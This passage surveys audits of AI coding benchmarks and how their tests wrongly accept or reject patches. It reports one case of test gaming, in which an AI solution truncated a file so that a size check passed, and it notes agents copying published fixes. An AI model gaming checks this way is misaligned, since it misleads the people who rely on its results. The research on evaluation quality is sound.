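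SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. It normally evaluates expressions as it builds them, but users can switch this off. One user did so, tried to create the point (1, 2), and got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. The error came from this check (shown, like the two patches below, in simplified form):

```python
if any(im(c) for c in point):
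    raise ValueError('Imaginary coordinates are not permitted.')
```

The function `im(c)` returns the imaginary part of a coordinate. With evaluation off, it returns an expression that Python treats as true whatever the coordinate is, so the check rejects every point. The maintainers' fix asks explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero:

```python
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in point):
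```

CodeStory, an AI system, instead put the old check inside a condition, so that it runs only when evaluation is on:

```python
if evaluate:
    if any(im(c) for c in point):
```

The user's error disappears with either patch. Their behaviour differs in one case out of four:

| Point to create | Maintainers' patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coordinates, evaluation on | Creates the point | Creates the point |
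| Ordinary coordinates, evaluation off (the reported bug) | Creates the point | Creates the point |
| An imaginary coordinate, evaluation on | Error | Error |
| An imaginary coordinate, evaluation off | Error | Creates an invalid point |

No hidden test covered the last case, so the benchmark counted the issue as resolved. The patch also made the library worse in that case, because the old code rejected imaginary coordinates.

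The fault appears only when two conditions occur together, and tests covering every pair of settings would have caught it. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another such fault, in a patch for the plotting library seaborn. A function that fits a curve had to handle missing values in its x and y data. The project's test had missing values in both. One system's patch removed missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths, so it failed when only x had missing values.

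In other cases the untested behaviour is elsewhere in the program. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The tests check a function that makes text safe to display, but not a later function that creates links and needs a matching change. A tester would have to know how the two functions are connected to think of testing the second.

### Comparing patches with the reference

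The SymPy patch was one of 877 that Wang and colleagues audited. Three systems, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, had produced the patches for SWE-bench Verified, and every patch had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that 93 developers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

Wang and colleagues began by running all of each project's test files, not only those the original pull request edited. They left out tests of coding style and tests with unstable results. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes, which lowered the systems' resolved rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. The projects already had these tests, so catching these failures takes only more computing time.

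Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find faults that no existing test would catch. It traces which functions lead to the code that either of two patches changed. It then gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each patch and discards unstable ones. It found differences in behaviour for 260 patches (29.6%), and the projects' own tests had missed 215 of these. On 133 of the patches, Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose test generators, which found no differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56. Those generators are designed to run as much code as possible, not to target the places where two patches diverge.

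A patch that differs from the reference is not necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 certainly right. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something unrelated to the issue, 6 fixed only some of the reported cases, 3 changed behaviour unnecessarily and 2 contained plain coding errors.

They could not decide about the other 51. One of these fixes a crash in the plotting library matplotlib when a user saves a figure to a file. When the figure is reloaded, its drawing surface is empty with the system's patch but available with the reference patch. The issue does not specify what should happen to the drawing surface.

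Wang and colleagues traced 8 of the 22 wrong patches (36.4%) to faulty changes that had no counterpart in the reference patch. In the whole sample, the system's patch differed from the reference because it added something in 21 cases and because it left something out in only 4. One Django patch fixed the reported bug but also repeated a neighbouring line, which put duplicate entries into a list. Tests written for an issue are poorly suited to catching such errors, because contributors have little reason to test changes that nobody requested.

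At a rate of 22 in 77, about 74 of the 260 differing patches would be wrong. Adding 23 patches that failed the projects' own tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged brings the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. Wang and colleagues estimate that the systems' resolved rates were a little over 6 points too high. These figures count none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were, the share of wrong patches would be 31%.

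The same problem appeared in older research on automatic repair. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. In generated tests, 16 of them behaved differently from the reference patch. Inspection showed that ten of these had been mislabelled and the other six were false alarms, some caused by inputs that the program was never meant to accept.

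### Stronger suites for every task

Each PatchDiff test targets one patch. Two other audits added tests to the benchmark itself and ran them on patches from dozens of systems, with very different results.

For UTBoost, Yu, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to find the files, functions and lines where a new test belonged and then write the test. When a patch and the reference behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate. The audit found 345 wrongly accepted patches across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection.

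SWE-bench accepted some wrong patches because it misread the test logs, not because tests were missing. Its log parser could misinterpret an entry that ran over two lines. In one task it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting the parser exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Lite and 79 on SWE-bench Verified.

The new tests exposed weaknesses in 23 tasks on Lite and 26 on Verified. In these tasks, they rejected 28.4% of the previously passing patches on Lite and 15.7% on Verified. These rates cover only tasks with known weaknesses, so they don't apply to the whole benchmark. The leading system's score on Verified fell by just 1.4 points, from 55.0% to 53.6%.

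Some of the same researchers found far more a year later. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the Verified tests in two stages. The first deals with coverage gaps, where tests never run the relevant code. It uses program slicing, which starts from the lines a patch changed and follows data and control flow to find the lines that affect them or depend on them. The analysis stays within one function or class to keep it manageable. A language model then writes tests for any of these lines that the existing tests don't run.

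The second stage looks for "semantic blind spots", where tests run the code but don't detect that it is wrong. A language model writes mutants of the reference patch that still pass the original tests but contain a subtle mistake. In the calendar, such a mutant might merge two ranges by keeping the end date of the longer one. It would pass both the conference and holiday test and the trip and workshop test. But given a trip from 1 to 10 March and a meeting from 9 to 12 March, it would end the busy period on the 10th instead of the 12th. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference. If a wrong mutant passes, the tool adds a test to reject it. If an equivalent one fails, the tool loosens the test that rejected it.

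Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems at the end of 2025:

- The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), spread over 251 of the 500 tasks.
- Resolved rates fell by 14.6 points on average.
- The leading system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, and the second-placed system took the lead.

When they replayed the UTBoost tests on the same patches, only 105 failed.

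The top five systems had started within 2.4 points (12 tasks) of one another, so small differences in how much each one lost were enough to reorder them. Across all 30 systems, the old and new rankings were still fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean no change.

Adding the mutants helped more than filling the coverage gaps. Tests that a model wrote without either stage exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Filling the coverage gaps raised this to only 198, consistent with the earlier evidence on coverage, and adding the mutants raised it to 251.

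It is less certain how many of the 2,184 rejected patches are wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that required incidental details of the reference patch. They rewrote or removed those tests before computing the final results. Excluding these 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches.

Yu, Cao and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 with incomplete fixes. All 100 received some error label, whereas Wang and colleagues could not decide about two-thirds of their sample. The difference in method may partly explain this, since the SWE-ABS tests had already been checked for excessive detail. But one of Yu, Cao and colleagues' examples is debatable. An issue asked Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The reference patch converts the password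 to text first, and 25 passing patches don't, so they crash if the password was entered as a number. Those patches are wrong only if Django should accept such a password, and the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, does not mention this.

### Whether generated tests can tell right from wrong

Nearly all of these audits rely on tests that language models wrote. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well such tests separate right patches from wrong ones. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. About a third of the patches had passed the source benchmarks' official tests. They then had coding systems write their own tests for each issue and ran these on the patches.

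A good test suite should fail on the original faulty code, pass with the reference patch, accept every other correct patch and reject every wrong one. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol, met the first two requirements in 59.3% of tasks but all four in only 9.2%. Meeting all four is a strict standard because an average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones, and a single misjudged patch counts as failure. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones.

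GPT-5.6 Sol's test for the web server Caddy wrongly accepted one patch and wrongly rejected another. The issue concerned a setting that lists several network addresses. The test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the list is empty, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The issue did not specify either behaviour.

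These figures are less alarming than they seem because the audits discard or repair any new test that the reference patch fails, which removes many mistaken expectations. Tests that the reference passes only because of some incidental choice can still remain.

Lu and colleagues tried to remove tasks with weak tests, but they label a patch correct if it passes the official tests. If some of those patches contain faults, the score of a generated test that rejects them may be too low.

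### One method on five benchmarks

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real faults from incidental differences without human reviewers. An AI agent divides the task description into requirements and looks for ones that a passing solution may violate. It writes a test for each suspected fault and keeps the test only if the reference solution passes and the audited solution fails. A second agent then judges whether the task description requires the behaviour that the test checks, without using the reference solution as a guide.

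The audit covered 4,487 passing attempts by 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rejected 1,545 of them (34.4%). One rejected attempt came from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks with newly written tests. The task required one compressed snapshot to be smaller than another. The solution cut off the end of the file until it was short enough, with a comment about forcing it "to be strictly smaller if possible". The file could no longer be decompressed, but the official test compared only the lengths. This is test gaming, which means getting a check to accept code that doesn't do the task the check stands for. In training, the same test would have rewarded this solution.

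The share of passing attempts that Yao and colleagues rejected ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a collection of very long projects. It would be easy to conclude that tests get much weaker as tasks get longer. But fewer attempts succeed on the harder benchmarks, and the arithmetic in the theory section showed that this alone makes a passing result less trustworthy. Yao and colleagues' counts make it possible to estimate f separately, if every attempt that failed the official tests was wrong and every verdict of the audit was right:

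| Benchmark | Attempts that passed | Passing attempts that the audit rejected | Estimated share of wrong attempts that passed (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 64.7% | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 35.4% | 53.6% | 23% |

By this estimate, about a quarter of wrong attempts pass the tests on each of the five benchmarks. Passing results are less reliable on the harder benchmarks almost entirely because fewer attempts there are correct. This supports the view that passing results will become more trustworthy as models improve, even if the tests stay the same. It also suggests that the newer benchmarks' tests catch about the same share of wrong attempts as the older ones, although some were written specifically to avoid the older tests' weaknesses.

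The estimate has several weaknesses. Some attempts that failed the official tests were probably correct, and their number may differ between benchmarks. Yao and colleagues used only GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but several models on the other three benchmarks. They audited only two SWE-Marathon tasks, with 28 passing attempts.

The verdicts also depend on the audit method. Yao and colleagues ran the SWE-ABS procedure on the passing attempts from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, using the same language model as in their own audit. SWE-ABS rejected 8.5% of the attempts, while their audit rejected 43%. Only about half of the attempts that SWE-ABS rejected were also rejected by their audit. They attribute the gap to SWE-ABS writing its tests before examining any solution, so the tests rely on guesses about where systems will go wrong.

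Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper variant of their audit, which reuses a test from one attempt on all other attempts at the same task. The full audit had rejected only 49% of the attempts that this variant rejected. They attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions, which also left Wang and colleagues undecided about 51 patches.

Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only 34% of the DeepSWE patches labeled "right". If the full audit is roughly accurate about DeepSWE, many of those patches may have deserved rejection.

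### False passes by level

None of these studies applied one method at every scale from single functions to whole programs. Yao and colleagues come closest, but the smallest unit they audit is a repository change, and they use different models on different benchmarks. The other studies differ in the systems they audited, how they selected patches, and what they accepted as proof of a fault.

For the same 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from 7.6% to 26.8%. The highest figure is from *SWE-Proof* (2026), where an auditor looks for any test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails. Under that rule alone, a patch would count as wrong even if it differed from the reference only in behavior that the issue doesn't specify. The table also includes an early manual check, described in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), of patches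 that SWE-agent produced with GPT-4.

The table therefore can't give a clean curve from function to repository. Its figures also have different denominators, so nobody should average them.

| Level | Source and material | Finding | Basis for calling a solution wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Liu and colleagues: HumanEval, 14 models | Scores fall by up to 15% on average | Output differs from the reference on a valid input |
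| Class | *User Centric Evaluation of Code Generation Tools*: ClassEval | No false-pass count; tests run 99.75% of statements | None |
| Repository change | *What's in a Benchmark?*: SWE-bench, 251 patches from one system | 12.75% wrong | People read the patches |
| | Wang and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, 877 patches | 7.8% fail the projects' own tests; about 11% wrong in all | Existing tests, and people's judgment of a sample |
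| | Yu, Zhu and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, 584 patches for 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% wrong | New tests, with human review |
| | Yu, Cao and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, 11,041 patches | 19.8% rejected | New tests, after removal of overly specific ones |
| | *SWE-Proof*: SWE-bench Verified | 26.8% overturned | Any test that separates the patch from the reference |
| | Yao and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, 805 attempts | 7.6% rejected | Tests of stated requirements, with an AI reviewer |
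| | Yao and colleagues: SWE-Bench Pro, 751 attempts | 29.2% rejected | Same |
| | Yao and colleagues: DeepSWE, 2,848 attempts at longer tasks | 43.5% rejected | Same |
| Very long project | Yao and colleagues: SWE-Marathon, 28 attempts at two tasks | 53.6% rejected | Same |

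## Audits that look for correct code failing its tests

Code that failed its tests is harder to audit than code that passed. A single input that gives a wrong result proves that a passing solution is faulty. A failing solution may be wrong, or it may be correct and the test unfair. To decide, someone has to compare the solution with a task description in ordinary language, and people can disagree about what the description requires.

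### Why larger tasks have more valid solutions

A test has to call the code by name, supply inputs in the right form and compare the result with the expected one. A task description for `merge_ranges` can state the name, the input and the output in one sentence.

Suppose the task is to let colleagues book meeting rooms. The original programmer wrote a function `book_room(room, start, end)`, which raises a `RoomTaken` error if the room is already booked. The tests call that function and check for that error. Another programmer writes a `Room` class with a `reserve` method that returns `False` in the same situation. Users would notice no difference, but the second version fails every test because `book_room` doesn't exist.

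Suppose the tests depend on k details that the description leaves open, and a correct solution has a chance q of matching the tests on each one. The chance that it matches on all of them is

q^k

With q = 0.9, a correct solution passes 90% of the time if one detail is open, 59% if five are, and 12% if twenty are. The formula treats the details as independent and leaves out the help programmers get from a project's existing conventions. Still, larger tasks usually leave more details open, so the same style of testing should reject more correct work as tasks grow.

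A benchmark's makers can accept this loss, or they can state the required names, inputs and messages in advance. The second option is fairer, but it takes those decisions away from the system they are evaluating. This hardly matters for a single function, but for a whole program, the list of files, classes and functions that the tests use is a large part of the architecture. The makers can reduce the problem by testing only through a web page or a command line, but they must then specify that interface and usually write new tests.

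### The hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from 1,699 that experts had screened for unfair tests. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks.

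The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- 35.5% had narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation;
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for features that the description doesn't mention;
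- 5.1% had other problems.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show declared types. The original fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A solution that puts the same logic elsewhere fails with an import error before the tests check any diagram. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one.

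In one example of a wide test, from SymPy, the original pull request fixed three problems in one function, and its tests cover all three. The task description mentions only one, so models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and any flawed tasks that o3 solved reliably would add to that number. If no system could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the 80.9% that the best system had reached.

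However, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked nearly impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it got the parameter from training data about a later version of Django. Strict tests can therefore favour a model trained on the original fix over one that produces a different correct solution.

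An earlier estimate, from Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), was much lower. They examined 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They also considered their standard strict, so the gap between the two audits shows how much the results depend on the reviewers and the choice of tasks. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to retire the benchmark, because calling it contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores, as The Decoder notes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*.

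### Loosening the tests

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) studied strict tests across whole benchmarks rather than only in the hardest tasks. They gave two language models the description and tests for each task, but not the repository or the original fix. They asked each model whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write from the description would pass the fail-to-pass tests, and flagged a task only if both models answered no.

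They first tried this on tasks whose quality was already known. The models flagged 89% of the 112 tasks that human audits had found too strict, and 4% of the 94 tasks that both human reviewers and nearly all leading AI systems had handled without trouble. These were clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

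In one flagged Django task, a form for choosing dates crashes if someone submits an extremely large year. The test requires the repaired form to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A developer could instead stop the crash by returning the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, but this fix would fail the test.

The 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks may also be harder, so this gap doesn't prove that their tests are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the tests only where they required something the task descriptions left open. Each loosened suite still had to fail on the original faulty code and pass on the reference patch. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests but broken nothing else, 61% passed when regraded with the loosened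 suites.

Loosening almost any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control. They had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of similar failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, which suggests that the original tests correctly rejected them. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests are too strict, but it doesn't establish that every patch in the 61% is correct. One of the judging models also loosened the tests, so the judging and loosening were not independent.

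If every newly accepted patch were correct, each leading system would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. The SWE-ABS audit lowered leading systems' scores by 14.6 points on average. Both figures may be too high. If both were accurate, the tests would misgrade more than a hundred of each system's 500 patches, but its score would be only about 6 points too high.

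### What happened when the descriptions grew longer

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose added requirements and interface descriptions are meant to make the tests fairer. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them by running tests and inspecting the repositories, and a researcher made the final decision on each, labelling 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task, and 249 (34.1%) were labelled as broken. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed,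 so both could have missed some flaws.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too weak. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from the model Claude. The audit found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests require a faulty "is not one of" operator, so a correct implementation fails.

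The post also objects that the added requirements describe much more of the original solution than the tests need. A system that follows them has fewer design decisions to make, and the tests may not check whether it followed them. Some tests were still unfair even with the longer descriptions.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, used a language model to judge patches for 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. If the tests reject 24% of correct solutions, a system that always wrote correct code would score 76%, below the 80.3% that OpenAI reports. The 30 tasks may have had stricter tests than average, or the judge may have accepted some faulty patches.

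### Repairing 480 tasks

Dan, Da and colleagues, who include some of the original benchmark's creators, made a much larger repair for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Automated audits compared the instructions with the tests and reference patches. Four configurations of strong AI systems also attempted every task, and a language model classified each failure as the fault of the system or the task. This second audit flagged 39 tasks that the comparison had missed. Dan and colleagues explain that some faults appear only when a capable system writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

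Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks. Instructions had to state any behaviour that a hidden test checked, but were not supposed to explain how the original programmer had implemented it. The engineers corrected instructions but did not change the tests. When a problem could be fixed only by changing a test, they usually removed the task.

One task for the security scanner vuls asks for code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The instruction said to use the name of an application's folder if the application's own name couldn't be read. Two configurations followed it and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample` because the original code removed the `.app` ending, which the instruction didn't mention. No configuration had solved the task before the engineers added that detail to the instruction. All five systems that Dan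 and colleagues tried afterwards solved it.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then implemented each corrected instruction. The correction went into the benchmark only if this new solution passed the hidden tests. This check shows that a person can pass using the written instruction alone, but not that every valid solution would pass, because another engineer might choose differently where the instruction still leaves a detail unspecified.

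Across the whole project, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. The table counts each task once, under the defect that its main edit addressed:

| Defect | Repaired | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 | 141 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| The grading program or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | 247 |
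| Tests are insufficient | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| The instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Other | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** | **480** |

The 480 repaired tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but that figure is not the share of solutions that the old tests graded wrongly. For 223 of these tasks, Dan and colleagues changed only grading files. Some of these changes fixed grading runs that ran out of memory or time because they tested an entire repository when only one part was needed. The 156 tasks with unstated or contradictory requirements, 21% of the benchmark, are a better measure of mismatches between instructions and tests.

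Zheng and colleagues made a smaller repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, at about the same time. Aggarwal and Hu report that Zheng's team started with 119 tasks publicly identified as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. The team checked its revisions by running AI models, whereas Dan and colleagues used engineers. A model's success is weaker evidence than an engineer's that an instruction is sufficient, because the model may remember the original fix.

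Both projects also restricted internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some agents had found and copied published fixes, and that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason.

### What a score of 99.4% shows

On the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, which means it fails only four. Dan and colleagues also report scores on 51 especially difficult tasks:

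| System | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

These scores are strong evidence that current systems no longer fail many repository tasks for lack of ability. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration had failed 18 of them before the repairs, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. In another task, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to edit, so the old grading program couldn't apply the tests. This caused 44 failed runs on the old version and none on the new one.

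It is harder to say how much of the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% came from the repairs, because the models had also improved and V2 leaves out 89 of the original tasks. Some models may also have learned the published fixes during training, which blocking internet access can't undo.

The repairs also did less to stop wrong solutions from passing. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with insufficient tests, but the engineers did not write new tests for them. One removed task concerned a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. Its tests checked only what happened when the cache failed, so a version that never stored or returned anything would have passed. The audit of the original benchmark described in the previous section rejected 29.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing attempts. A comparable audit of V2 would show how often wrong solutions still pass.

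The repairs also cast doubt on the previous section's estimate that about a quarter of wrong attempts pass on each of five benchmarks. That estimate depends on every failing attempt being wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 51.4% of its attempts in the audit of SWE-Bench Pro and 95.5% on V2. The two groups used different procedures, but at least some of the earlier failures were probably correct solutions. If half of those failures were correct, the estimated share of wrong attempts that passed would rise from 24% to 38%, and the apparent agreement between the benchmarks might be a coincidence.

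Even if all the passing patches were correct, the score would reveal little about design, because the instructions specify the new interfaces and any behaviour that the tests check. A high score shows that a system can implement a detailed specification inside an existing program, but not whether it would have chosen a good interface itself.

### Tests written for more than one solution

DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark, doesn't take its tests from a project's history. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 repositories. According to its description on Harbor, a platform for running benchmarks, DeepSWE accepts any solution with the right observable behaviour, whatever its internal names or structure.

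Datacurve's own audit found that these tests rejected only 1.1% of correct solutions and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones. The low rejection rate suggests that careful authors can avoid most overly strict tests. The low acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with the previous section's audit, which rejected 43.5% of DeepSWE's passing attempts. The two audits count different things, but that can't explain such a large gap. The previous section's audit backed each rejection with a failing test, which is stronger evidence than a model's opinion, although it also relied partly on a model's judgment.

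Tests that allow many solutions can easily allow wrong ones too. For example, the DeepSWE test that accepted an unreadable compressed file didn't prescribe any method of compression. To avoid both rejecting correct solutions and accepting wrong ones, a test writer has to describe what all correct solutions share, with enough precision to exclude the wrong ones. Another benchmark, FrontierCode, adapts its tests to each solution.

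### Whole programs and their interfaces

In most benchmarks where AI systems write whole programs, someone else has already made many of the architectural decisions, so these benchmarks test architecture less than they might seem to.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *Commit0* from 54 existing Python libraries (collections of code for other programs to use). They emptied the body of every public function and deleted the private functions, which other programs are not supposed to call. An AI system receives the remaining files, the documentation and the tests, and has to make the library work again. Zhao and colleagues score the system only by the share of tests that pass.

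The original maintainers had therefore already chosen the files and the public functions, including their names and inputs, which leaves the system to choose the algorithms and private helper functions. In the calendar example, the system would receive a file with an empty `book_room` function. It would have to work out how to detect a double booking, but not whether bookings belong in that file or whether other code should call that function.

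*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gives systems less freedom than it appears to. Each of its 104 tasks starts with an empty folder and a written document, and the paper presents designing the architecture as part of the agent's job. It criticises Commit0 for providing the project structure and function signatures (each function's name, inputs and output), but its own documents include the expected directory structure and the signatures of the classes and functions that the tests use.

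The benchmark's makers had little choice, because they grade each new library with the original project's tests. They used a program to list the functions and classes in the original code, and human annotators then described each one. The paper acknowledges that omitting or misdescribing a required interface could make a task impossible. The room-booking example has the same problem, but here it applies to an entire library.

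An agent can still organise the private code as it likes, and keeping a large project consistent is hard. Many solutions failed because their files couldn't import one another or because their functions didn't match the expected signatures. The best system in December 2025 passed 40.2% of the tests on average, and no system passed every test on more than five of the 104 tasks. Those scores are from older models, but a current model's score would also mainly show how well it can fill in a library whose public structure someone else has chosen.

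The newer *DeNovoSWE* (2026) uses the same approach to create tasks in which systems generate entire repositories. In one step, a language model receives the original project's introduction, its file structure and the names of the functions that the tests call, then outlines what the documentation should cover. This method can produce many tasks automatically, but the documentation starts from an existing architecture.

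FrontierSWE, a benchmark from the company Proximal, includes tasks that could give a system more freedom in how it organizes its code. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit and a score from 0 to 100%. One is to rewrite git, a program for tracking changes to code, in the language Zig. Because git has established commands and file formats, tests could run those commands and compare the results without depending on how the new program is divided into modules.

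With tests of that kind, an agent would have to choose an architecture, and a very bad choice might prevent it from finishing. But two working versions with very different structures, like the two versions of Parnas's index program, could get the same score. Epoch AI lists separate scores for implementation, performance and research, but none for how easily someone could change the result later. The performance tasks have a similar limit, since a faster program may be harder to maintain.

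| Benchmark | Who chose the modules? | Who chose the interface? | What does the score measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | The original maintainers | The original maintainers | Share of tests that pass |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Mostly the original maintainers, through the expected directory structure | The original maintainers | Share of tests that pass |
| FrontierSWE, git task | The agent, if the tests only run commands | Git's developers | Success at the task, from 0 to 100% |

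A benchmark could also compare the structure of the new program with that of the original. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) measures structural similarity alongside correctness when AI systems recreate Python libraries. This comparison captures something that behavioural tests miss, but it can also penalise a valid design for differing from the original, as a test that requires the name `get_annotation` does. For example, if the original were Parnas's first version, a system that produced his better second version would lose points.

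## Expert review of code that passed its tests

A reviewer who knows the project can accept a design that the original programmer never considered, and reject a patch that works but would make the project harder to maintain. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. A rejection can also mean that the code is wrong, that it will be hard to change, or only that it breaks a project convention.

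### Eighteen tasks from two large projects

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared test results with human review on a small scale. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, chose 15 tasks from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and 3 from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average, with a range of 20 minutes to four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the human authors' tests.

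The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR staff then read 15 attempts on different tasks, 4 of which had passed. They asked whether the project could merge the code without substantial extra work, and looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
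|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

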